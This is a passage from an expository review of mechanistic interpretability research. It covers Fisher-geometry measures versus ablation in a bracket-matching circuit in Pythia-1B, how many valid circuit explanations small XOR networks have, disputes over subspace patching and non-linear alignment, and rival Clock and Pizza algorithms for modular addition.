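*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) studies directions along which the Fisher matrix's sensitivity falls to zero as the weights approach an exact fit. If K is proportional to t^(2k) at distance t from the fit, the sensitivity falls as t^(2(k − 1)) and the direction adds 1/(2k) to λ. Along a sloppy direction, by contrast, the sensitivity is small but not zero.

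Some dead directions come from the architecture alone. LayerNorm, a step in many transformers, subtracts the average from a list of activations, rescales them, and multiplies each by a learned number γ. If the entries are 1, 1 and −2, which already average zero, and γ is 1, 2 and 4, the outputs are 1, 2 and −8, ignoring the rescaling. Dividing each output by its γ and adding the results gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the sum is zero for every input. LayerNorm also adds a learned constant, which shifts this sum by a fixed amount. The activations therefore never vary in the direction 1/γ, and weights that read only from that direction can't carry any information about the input.

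Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, checked this prediction on 14 transformer models, including several from the Pythia family. With random weights, the predicted direction matched the measured one to four decimal places in all nine models with LayerNorm. It was absent from the five that use RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the average. Training then created more dead directions. The direction 1/γ exists before the network has learned anything, so finding it gives no evidence about any circuit.

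### A circuit found by intervention

Ji and colleagues needed a circuit that researchers had identified without using geometry, so that they could test whether the geometry of the weights reveals anything about mechanism. They chose bracket matching, in which the model reads a string such as "( [ ] (" and has to predict which closing bracket comes next. A simple algorithm solves the task with a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes the top one when it reads a closing bracket. The correct closing bracket is the one that matches the top of the stack.

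Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The final model ranks the correct closing bracket first among all tokens at 59.5 per cent of the scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also valid at that position. When only the four types of closing bracket are compared, the correct one ranks first 86 per cent of the time.

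Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero in turn. They then started from a heavily ablated model and restored components greedily until it recovered 80 per cent of the original preference for the correct bracket over a wrong one. Further tests, including patching along single paths, assigned roles to 26 components:

| Step of the algorithm | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
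| Update the stack | The MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Find the type of bracket to close | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | The MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 |

The strongest evidence comes from removing specific information instead of whole components. Ji and colleagues found 24 directions in the residual stream that encode which places in the stack are occupied and by which type of bracket. When they removed these directions from the outputs of the components that update the stack, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. So the model does use something like a stack. But the four kinds of information Ji and colleagues named don't account for everything. When 24 components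 could write only in the directions for those four kinds, the model kept 76 per cent of its preference for the correct bracket.

The list of components in the circuit is less certain than the role of the stack directions. In another test, Ji and colleagues removed the directions that favour particular closing brackets from 15 components, and accuracy fell to 39.3 per cent. Seven of those 15 are heads outside the list of 26. A greedy search also returns one set of components without checking whether other sets would perform equally well.

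The roles of individual heads also changed during training. On strings with two types of bracket, one head in layer 7 contributed early, a second was prominent at step 3,000, and a third still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the model's preference for the correct bracket.

### Measuring the constraint on each component

For the geometric analysis, Ji and colleagues moved the weights of one component at a time, either an attention head (about 2.1 million weights) or an MLP (33.6 million), and kept the rest of the model fixed. They measured each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. They compared the model's predictions before and after each displacement using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

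The simplest summary is the Fisher trace, which is half the sum of the component's Fisher eigenvalues. It gives the average rise in KL divergence for a small random displacement, but a few very stiff directions can dominate it.

The effective count of constrained directions treats stiff directions more equally. With eigenvalues μᵢ, it is

q = ½ Σᵢ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ)

where s sets the resolution. A direction adds about 1/2 if its eigenvalue is well above 1/s and almost nothing if it is well below. The table shows the difference for three imaginary directions, with s = 1,000.

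| Eigenvalues | Fisher trace | Effective count |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.01, 0.0001 | 0.505 | 1.00 |
| 2, 0.01, 0.0001 | 1.005 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.510 | 1.41 |

Making a stiff direction stiffer doubles the trace and leaves the count alone. Tightening a loose direction does the opposite.

If K is quadratic, the count approaches the local learning coefficient as s grows, but in Pythia-1B it never levelled off. It roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in s between 10,000 and a million. Like the sloppy models of biology, the spectrum has no gap separating constrained directions from free ones, so the number of constrained directions depends on the chosen resolution. But Pythia's spectrum contains more and more directions at smaller and smaller eigenvalues, whereas an even spread would add the same number with each tenfold increase in s.

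Earlier studies estimated the learning coefficient with a sampler that adds noise to the weights, pulls them towards low loss and towards their starting point, and averages the resulting losses. Ji and colleagues found that with standard settings the sampler moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size. None of its runs stayed in the region that preserved the model's predictions, and most of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. When the pull towards the starting point was strong enough to keep the weights nearby, it overwhelmed the effect of the loss.

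They therefore limited the displacements directly. In the region where predictions were preserved, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. At a resolution of 10,000, the correction for higher-order terms was typically about 0.03 per cent of the estimate. So at this scale, the learning coefficient estimate added almost no information to the Fisher matrix.

### Whether curvature follows causal effect

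Ji and colleagues compared each geometric measure with the KL divergence that resulted from setting the component's output to zero. They used six checkpoints to choose their settings and the other 148 for the comparison. For every component, they proceeded as follows:

1. Calculate how much the geometric measure and the ablation effect changed from each checkpoint to the next.
2. Replace the changes by their ranks, so that a few large jumps don't dominate.
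3. Remove whatever part of each series can be predicted from the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.
4. Correlate what remains.

For the Fisher trace, this partial rank correlation had a median of 0.51 across the 144 components and was positive for 97 per cent of them. Ji and colleagues measured 33 of the components again on a fresh set of bracket strings and got nearly the same result. When they compared the values themselves instead of the changes, the median was only 0.15.

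Ji and colleagues tested whether the figure of 0.51 means that the trace indicates what each component does. They paired each component's geometry with the wrong ablation effects, first using the median effect across all components and then the effect of another component chosen at random.

| Geometric measure | Component's own effect | Median effect of all components | Random other component |
|---|---|---|---|
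| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Effective count, s = 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The trace follows the model-wide trend almost as well as it follows the component's own effect. An experiment by Ji and colleagues helps to explain this. They combined weights from an earlier and a later checkpoint to find which weights had changed the trace. The component's own weights accounted for about 21 per cent of the change, those before it for 35 per cent, and the rest, mostly in later layers, for 44 per cent. How tightly behaviour constrains a component therefore depends largely on the rest of the network.

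The effective count is more specific to the component, but it works poorly inside the circuit, where it would be most useful. Its correlation with the component's own effect was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence mainly along directions that the behaviour already constrains. This growth raises the trace but not the count, as in the second row of the table of imaginary directions.

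The gain Fisher is by far the most specific measure. It is the curvature with respect to a single number, the factor that multiplies the component's whole output. Setting that factor to zero is the ablation, so the 0.97 correlation mainly shows that slightly weakening components and removing them completely give similar rankings. The measure is useful because it requires no choice of replacement value, but it provides little evidence about whether the looseness of millions of individual weights matters. After Ji and colleagues controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation effects.

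Geometry did better in a comparison of components at the final checkpoint. The 144 components ranked similarly by learning coefficient estimate and by ablation effect, with a correlation of 0.64 (0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs). On brackets in ordinary text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16 and was slightly negative among the heads, though that test had only 177 scored positions.

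The result also depends on the choice of coordinates, as it did in the JAK-STAT section. When Ji and colleagues displaced every weight by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the bracket strings and 0.56 on ordinary text. This changed both the relative scaling of the weights and the overall size of the displacements, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Researchers can use a ranking that shifts this much to choose which components to test, but not as a substitute for testing them.

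### Redundant heads

Measuring geometry one component at a time also fails to detect redundancy. For example, at step 32,000, removing all eight heads of layer 0 together reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, out of a total of about 3.55. The drops from removing each head separately added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the joint drop was 1.56 and the separate drops added up to 1.33, so the heads had become much less interchangeable.

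The sum of the eight Fisher traces followed the sum of the separate ablation effects, with a correlation of 0.71 between their changes. It didn't follow the joint effect, for which the correlation was 0.03. Ji and colleagues give a formula that shows how this can happen:

f(a, b) = a + b − ab

With a = b = 1, the output is 1. Setting either a or b to zero leaves it at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Small changes to either one alone also have no effect, so each parameter looks completely free when tested separately.

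Measuring pairs of components recovers a little of this information. The pairwise measure used here captures how each component changes the model's response to the other. It was weakly correlated with how far the effect of ablating both components departed from the effects of ablating each separately, with a median correlation of about 0.15 for 43 pairs from the circuit and about 0.05 for control pairs.

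### What behaviour leaves open

The two identical hidden units with output weights 3 and 1 show when loose weights matter for a circuit claim. Weights of 2 and 2, or 4 and 0, would give the same behaviour. But ablating the second unit removes a quarter of the output with weights 3 and 1, half with 2 and 2, and nothing with 4 and 0, where the unit isn't part of the circuit. Ji and colleagues make the general point that two implementations can have identical outputs and still respond differently to internal interventions.

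The three can't be told apart by behaviour alone, but ablating the unit in the actual network shows which one applies. The evidence that Pythia-1B uses its stack directions also comes from intervening on the actual network, so it would be equally strong if most of the model's weights could change without affecting its predictions.

Loose weights weaken the broader claim that any network with this behaviour must contain this circuit. They don't show which components belong to the circuit in Pythia-1B. We still wouldn't know that even if the behaviour determined every weight exactly.

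## Counting every explanation of a small XOR network

Pythia-1B has far too many possible circuits to test them all. Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that a computer could try every circuit, and almost every network had many explanations that passed the field's usual tests perfectly.

Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. A network has to build it from simpler steps, and it can do so in several ways. For example, XOR is the same as "at least one, and not both", or

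(A OR B) AND (A NAND B)

where NAND means "not both". The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

### Two search strategies

A researcher can look for a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They listed the sub-networks that connect the inputs to the output.
2. They ran each one alone, without the other units and connections, and calculated its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. A perfect circuit has an error of zero.
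3. For each perfect circuit, they looked for a logic gate to describe each unit. They chose a threshold, read activity above it as 1 and below it as 0, and checked whether some gate turned the values of the preceding units into this one. If this works for every unit, the result is a consistent mapping.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm, such as the formula above, and searches the network for units that carry out its steps. It tests those units with an interchange intervention, which patches the network and the algorithm in parallel. Both run on a "base" input, but one intermediate step takes the value it had on a second, "source" input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after patching. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs.

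### An interchange intervention by hand

An even smaller network is enough to show the procedure:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

An output above 0.5 counts as 1. The hypothesis is that h₁ carries OR and h₂ carries NAND, where zero activity in h₂ means "not both".

With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the base run has h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 0, and the source run has h₂ = 0. Putting the source's h₂ into the base run gives y = 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1. In the algorithm, OR stays at 1 and NAND changes from 0 to 1, so the output is also 1. The network and the algorithm also agree on the other 15 pairs for h₂ and on all 16 for h₁, so both steps have an IIA of 1.

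The test can reject a wrong hypothesis, such as that h₁ carries NAND. Under that hypothesis, the same swap would set h₁ to 1 and give y = 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0, but the algorithm still gives 1.

It can also accept too much. Suppose two identical units share the work of h₂:

y = h₁ − h₂ − h₃

Applying the same swap to h₂ alone gives 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, and again all 16 pairs agree. The same is true of h₃. "NAND is in h₂" and "NAND is in h₃" therefore both score perfectly, although the network needs both units. Without h₃, it would output 1 for the input (1, 1).

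### The counts

For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found the following:

| Strategy | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Perfect circuits | 85 |
| Circuit first | Average interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Circuit first | Interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Algorithm first | Perfect minimal mappings for two candidate formulas | 159 |

"Minimal" means they left out mappings already covered by another. Both formulas had perfect mappings, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

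They then trained many more networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. The circuit search also skipped circuits that used 70 per cent or more of the network, so the full totals would be higher.

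The number of explanations for each gate fell as the number of gates a network learned at once rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network with more to do should have fewer spare units. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

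### How many of the explanations are rivals

Most of these explanations are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition, but that definition counts even small differences as incompatibilities. Their appendix lists all the minimal mappings for one XOR network and all the interpretations of one of its circuits, so readers can check how much they differ.

Of the 56 formulas tested on this network, four fitted, with 12 mappings in total. Two of the four are the other two with some 0s and 1s relabelled. For instance, "at least one, and not both" is equivalent to "not (both or neither)", and a unit that signals "both" also signals "not both" if we swap its 0s and 1s. Treating these as the same leaves six mappings. All six place AND in the same first-layer unit and OR in one or both of the other two. They differ in which OR unit plays which role and in whether the formula includes a redundant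 second check of OR. Most of the ambiguity comes from duplicate units, like h₂ and h₃.

The circuit had 24 interpretations, and these also reduce to six. Many differ only in a gate's output for a combination of values that never occurs. For example, if one unit computes "not both" and another computes "neither", the second can't be 1 while the first is 0. Two gates that differ only in that case give the same values on all four inputs to the network.

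The remaining six differ in a more important way. In three of them the first unit is NAND and the second is NOR ("neither"), and in the other three these roles are reversed. Both assignments are possible because each unit's activity falls in steps as the number of 1s in the input rises from zero to two. A threshold between the top two levels gives NOR, and one between the bottom two gives NAND. If three values were allowed, both units could simply be described as tracking the number of 1s. The interchange interventions favour one assignment, since all 12 mappings place AND or NAND in the second unit.

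Circuits can also be nested. If adding a unit to a perfect circuit doesn't change its answers, the larger circuit is counted too. Méloux and colleagues don't report how many of the 85 circuits contain one another. The number of interpretations also grows exponentially with the size of a circuit, so large circuits dominate the totals. The figure of 45,543 therefore greatly overstates the number of rival mechanisms, although the network in the appendix still has more than one explanation after this merging.

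### Stricter standards

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which the smallest circuit is the wrong choice. Two units, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output. The smallest are {A} and {B}, and no rule that treats the two units alike can choose between them.

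Interventions can distinguish the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B}. If we force A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} remains.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring evidence that the parts an explanation leaves out don't matter, though they did not count how many explanations would pass. In the example with h₂ and h₃, the pair meets this requirement but neither single-unit location does. Patching h₃ from (1, 0) into (1, 1) changes the answer, so an explanation that mentions only h₂ leaves out something relevant.

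More varied inputs should help too, because XOR is easy to match by chance. Its four inputs allow only 16 possible assignments of outputs, so a sub-network with random outputs would match XOR one time in 16. A circuit in a language model has to match on far more inputs.

Méloux and colleagues varied the training inputs, which changes the network as well as the test. Adding noise during training reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The number of minimal mappings stayed at about ten per network.

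### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and an output. They searched only the part from the first three-unit layer to the output, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could connect to each of these, so the whole network has at least as many. This shows that the ambiguity also occurs outside logic gates. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network, and some of the 3,209 circuits may contain others.

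*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested three pretrained language models with two-step questions. The answer to one question about *The Lion King* is "Scar", but the model has to identify Simba first. Patching 12 neurons with their activity from a question about the film's main character changed the answer to "Simba". The 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

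| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions on which two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

This is weaker than finding two rival algorithms. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so two separate subsets may each add enough to the same total to determine the answer when the margin is small. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's output favored the correct answer by a small margin, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. The cutoff between the two groups was chosen after the results for one model were known, so this pattern needs confirmation.

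### A dispute about patching part of a layer

The interventions so far replaced a unit's whole activity. But a network may store a variable as a pattern across many units, which corresponds to a direction in the space of their activities. Subspace patching changes the activity only along such a direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by training it until interchange interventions have the desired effect.

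Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. In their toy network, an input x produces three hidden activities, (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Only the third unit transmits the signal. The first follows the input but affects nothing, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally raises both by the same amount until their sum matches the source. The sum must rise from 1 to 5, so each rises by 2, and the activities change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch created a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, which makes it look as if this direction carried the signal.

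Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each test sentence named two people, such as Mary and John, and stopped just as John was giving something to someone, so the model had to supply "Mary". The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name came first.

| What they patched | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
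|---|---|---|
| A direction in the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, keeping only the part that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Unlike the direction in the residual stream, the direction in the MLP depended on a part that has no influence of its own. Makelov and colleagues also found an even more effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers. This is their best evidence, because random weights contain no learned information about names.

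In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that such directions are a real part of how networks represent information, and that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because even h₃ fails it. They calculated that patching along what remains of the h₃ direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

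That figure depends on using the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one before patching along it, which gives an output of 5. But the misleading direction then passes the test as well, because the toy network's output depends on only one combination of hidden units. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

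Wu and colleagues were more persuasive about the experiments. By their usual measure, IIA, a score of 4.2 per cent means the search found nothing. They also objected to a second experiment, on factual knowledge, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

Both groups found the name order in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of about 70 per cent there and found hardly any of the information in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and checking any direction with further experiments.

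### Mappings that can fit anything

DAS normally uses linear mappings, which rotate the space of activities but can't bend it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
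2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. Some activity in each layer can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

If a layer's activity still identifies the input, a flexible mapping can compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have, then produce an activity that makes the network give the required output. The mapping is then computing the algorithm, regardless of what the network itself computes.

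Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100 per cent on a name-completion task with Pythia models whose weights were still random. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that never learned the task. With such mappings, a high score doesn't even show that the network can do the task.

Linear mappings were more informative. In a model with 410 million weights, their score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify restricting the mappings to linear ones in general, because some information in networks appears to be stored non-linearly. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

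Testing the mapping on new inputs is another check. A flexible mapping trained on one set of names scored poorly on sentences with different names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the mapping will generalize or that anyone could learn it from limited data. An IIA score therefore means little unless researchers state which mappings they allowed and how much the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

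### Explanations that only have to work

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation needs only to predict what the network will do and allow people to control it, so there is no need to choose between explanations that do both. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They read the dispute over subspaces the same way, since a direction found by DAS can be useful for prediction and control even if the network doesn't normally use it.

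Researchers who take the pragmatic view give up the claim that the network runs one particular algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to this view, but notes that anyone who makes the claim needs evidence that singles out the algorithm.

"NAND is in h₂" correctly predicts the result of all 16 interchange interventions, but it wrongly implies that deleting h₃ would change nothing. Without h₃, the network gets (1, 1) wrong. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that passing a test supports a stronger conclusion only if explanations that fail at the real goal would also fail the test. Someone who plans to remove part of a network therefore has to test removals, even if their explanation correctly predicts every interchange intervention.

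## Rival accounts of how networks add numbers on a clock

Modular addition can have thousands of possible inputs, while XOR has only four. Researchers have explained the networks that learn modular addition more completely than almost any others, but they still disagree about which algorithm those networks run.

The network's task is to add two numbers and output the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, or 8 + 7 = 3 (mod 12).

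### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. From its weights and activations they worked out an algorithm, now known as the Clock:

1. Turn each number n into a point on a circle, (cos wn, sin wn). The angle w is 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency.
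2. Combine the points for a and b into the point for their sum, using two identities from trigonometry:

   cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

   sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

For 8 + 7 (mod 12) with k = 1, w is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, the point (−0.5, −0.866), and 7 is at 210 degrees, the point (−0.866, −0.5). The identities give a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 for the sum. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, the position of 3.

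The right answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866. A second frequency helps separate them. With k = 5, neighbouring numbers are 150 degrees apart, and adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in its output scores. Removing those frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

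### Using the midpoint

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two transformers that added modulo 59 without errors. One had normal attention, and the other had attention fixed to weight every position equally. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the one with fixed attention seemed to combine them by a different algorithm, which the researchers call the Pizza.

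The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points. For 8 and 7, the midpoint is (−0.683, −0.683), at an angle of 225 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90, so the answer is again 3. The numbers 1 and 2 also add to 3. Their midpoint is at 45 degrees, on the same line through the centre, and doubling that angle also gives 90.

A network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs. If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| is roughly the cosine of the doubled angle, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 is roughly its sine, both scaled by the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the example, the two expressions equal 0 and 0.966. ReLU units can produce absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The Clock, however, has to multiply its inputs together, which normal attention makes possible.

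The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The two algorithms therefore give different scores:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

A Pizza network compensates by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that the fixed-attention network was 32.8 per cent accurate when they left it only one circle and 91.4 per cent accurate with three.

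Two measurements distinguished the networks:

| Measurement | Fixed attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of small changes to the first and second inputs | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Spread of the correct answer's score among pairs the same distance apart, divided by its overall spread | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The Pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint of the two inputs, so a small change to either input has the same effect. The correct answer's score also depends on the distance between the inputs, so it varies little among pairs the same distance apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

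The answers alone can't show which algorithm a network uses, because both networks always answer correctly. The second measurement needs the scores behind the answers, and the other tests need access to the network's internals.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As the amount varied, the networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other, and some may have used both, on different circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers they trained to perfect accuracy had clearly circular representations, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones did, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Neither algorithm has been shown to describe the networks without clearly circular representations.

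### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds of network run the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers. Suppose an answer between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

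Each neuron is active for a group of possible answers. The neurons of one frequency only narrow down the answer, but combining several frequencies leaves one answer clearly ahead. The groups correspond to exact remainders only when the frequency and the modulus share a factor, and are otherwise approximate. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of random frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the numbers they counted in trained networks grew the same way.

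They compare this with breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, two networks can use the same algorithm to narrow down the answer but carry it out with different arithmetic. The original dispute would then be partly about which level of description to use.

A later paper from some of the same researchers contradicts the original account. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the signals reaching the first layer of neurons after attention. For each frequency, the Clock should produce points on a circle and the Pizza points across a disc. They found the disc in both kinds of network, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They also trained 703 networks of each design and found that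 the neurons in the two attention designs had very similar response patterns. They conclude that the Clock doesn't occur naturally in practice.

The disc is strong evidence that attention doesn't multiply the inputs in the way the Clock requires, but it concerns only one stage of the computation. Zhong and colleagues measured the whole computation, from the inputs to the final scores, and found wide differences between their two networks. A complete account has to explain those differences too.

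He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a more detailed account of a simpler network, which adds its two inputs before a single layer of neurons. Each neuron responds to one frequency, and the wave in its output weights has twice the phase of the wave in its input weights. This resembles the Pizza's doubling of the angle. If the neurons square their input and their phases are evenly spread, their individual errors cancel and the score for one frequency is proportional to

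cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos w(a + b − c) = ½ cos w(a + b − c) + ¼ cos w(2a − c) + ¼ cos w(2b − c)

The left side is the Pizza formula with its first factor squared. The right side shows that the network also partly supports two wrong answers, 2a and 2b. For 8 + 7 (mod 23), adding all 11 frequencies gives the correct answer (15) a score of 5.25, the two wrong answers (16 and 14) about 2.4 each, and every other answer −0.5. The proof by He and colleagues uses neurons that square their input, but they found the same wave patterns in trained ReLU networks. They also showed that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the random starting weights determine which one dominates. Two networks can therefore use the same algorithm with different frequencies.

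The number of neurons can vary too. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 and found the same wave-based algorithm under every training method that led to generalization. They measured how evenly a layer's 256 neurons shared the work, using the sizes aᵢ of their outgoing weights:

effective number of neurons = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²

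Standard training gave about 154. With an equally strong training signal for every neuron, the number rose to about 254, while accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. The more evenly spread circuits tolerated the deletion of neurons better. The concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting neurons they had barely used. This difference matters to someone who plans to delete neurons, though not to someone who only wants to know how the network adds.

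### Combining permutations

A similar dispute concerns other groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members into a third. One example is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which combine by doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Clock to such groups. In their account, the network represents the two rearrangements it is given as matrices, multiplies them, and chooses the rearrangement whose matrix matches the product.

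Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and argued that the network relies on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of the group. A typical block contains the 24 rearrangements that move a particular object to a particular place. The two inputs to a neuron cancel when the answer is in its block. Otherwise the neuron can activate and shift the output towards answers outside the block.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. The missing structure is easiest to picture with four objects, where the matrices can rotate and reflect a tetrahedron to rearrange its corners. With five objects, the corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, so a complete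 circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they have both properties the earlier researchers had noticed.

This also explained why networks learn one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another. The less common set needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the matrices a particular network learns still depend on its random starting weights.

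### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

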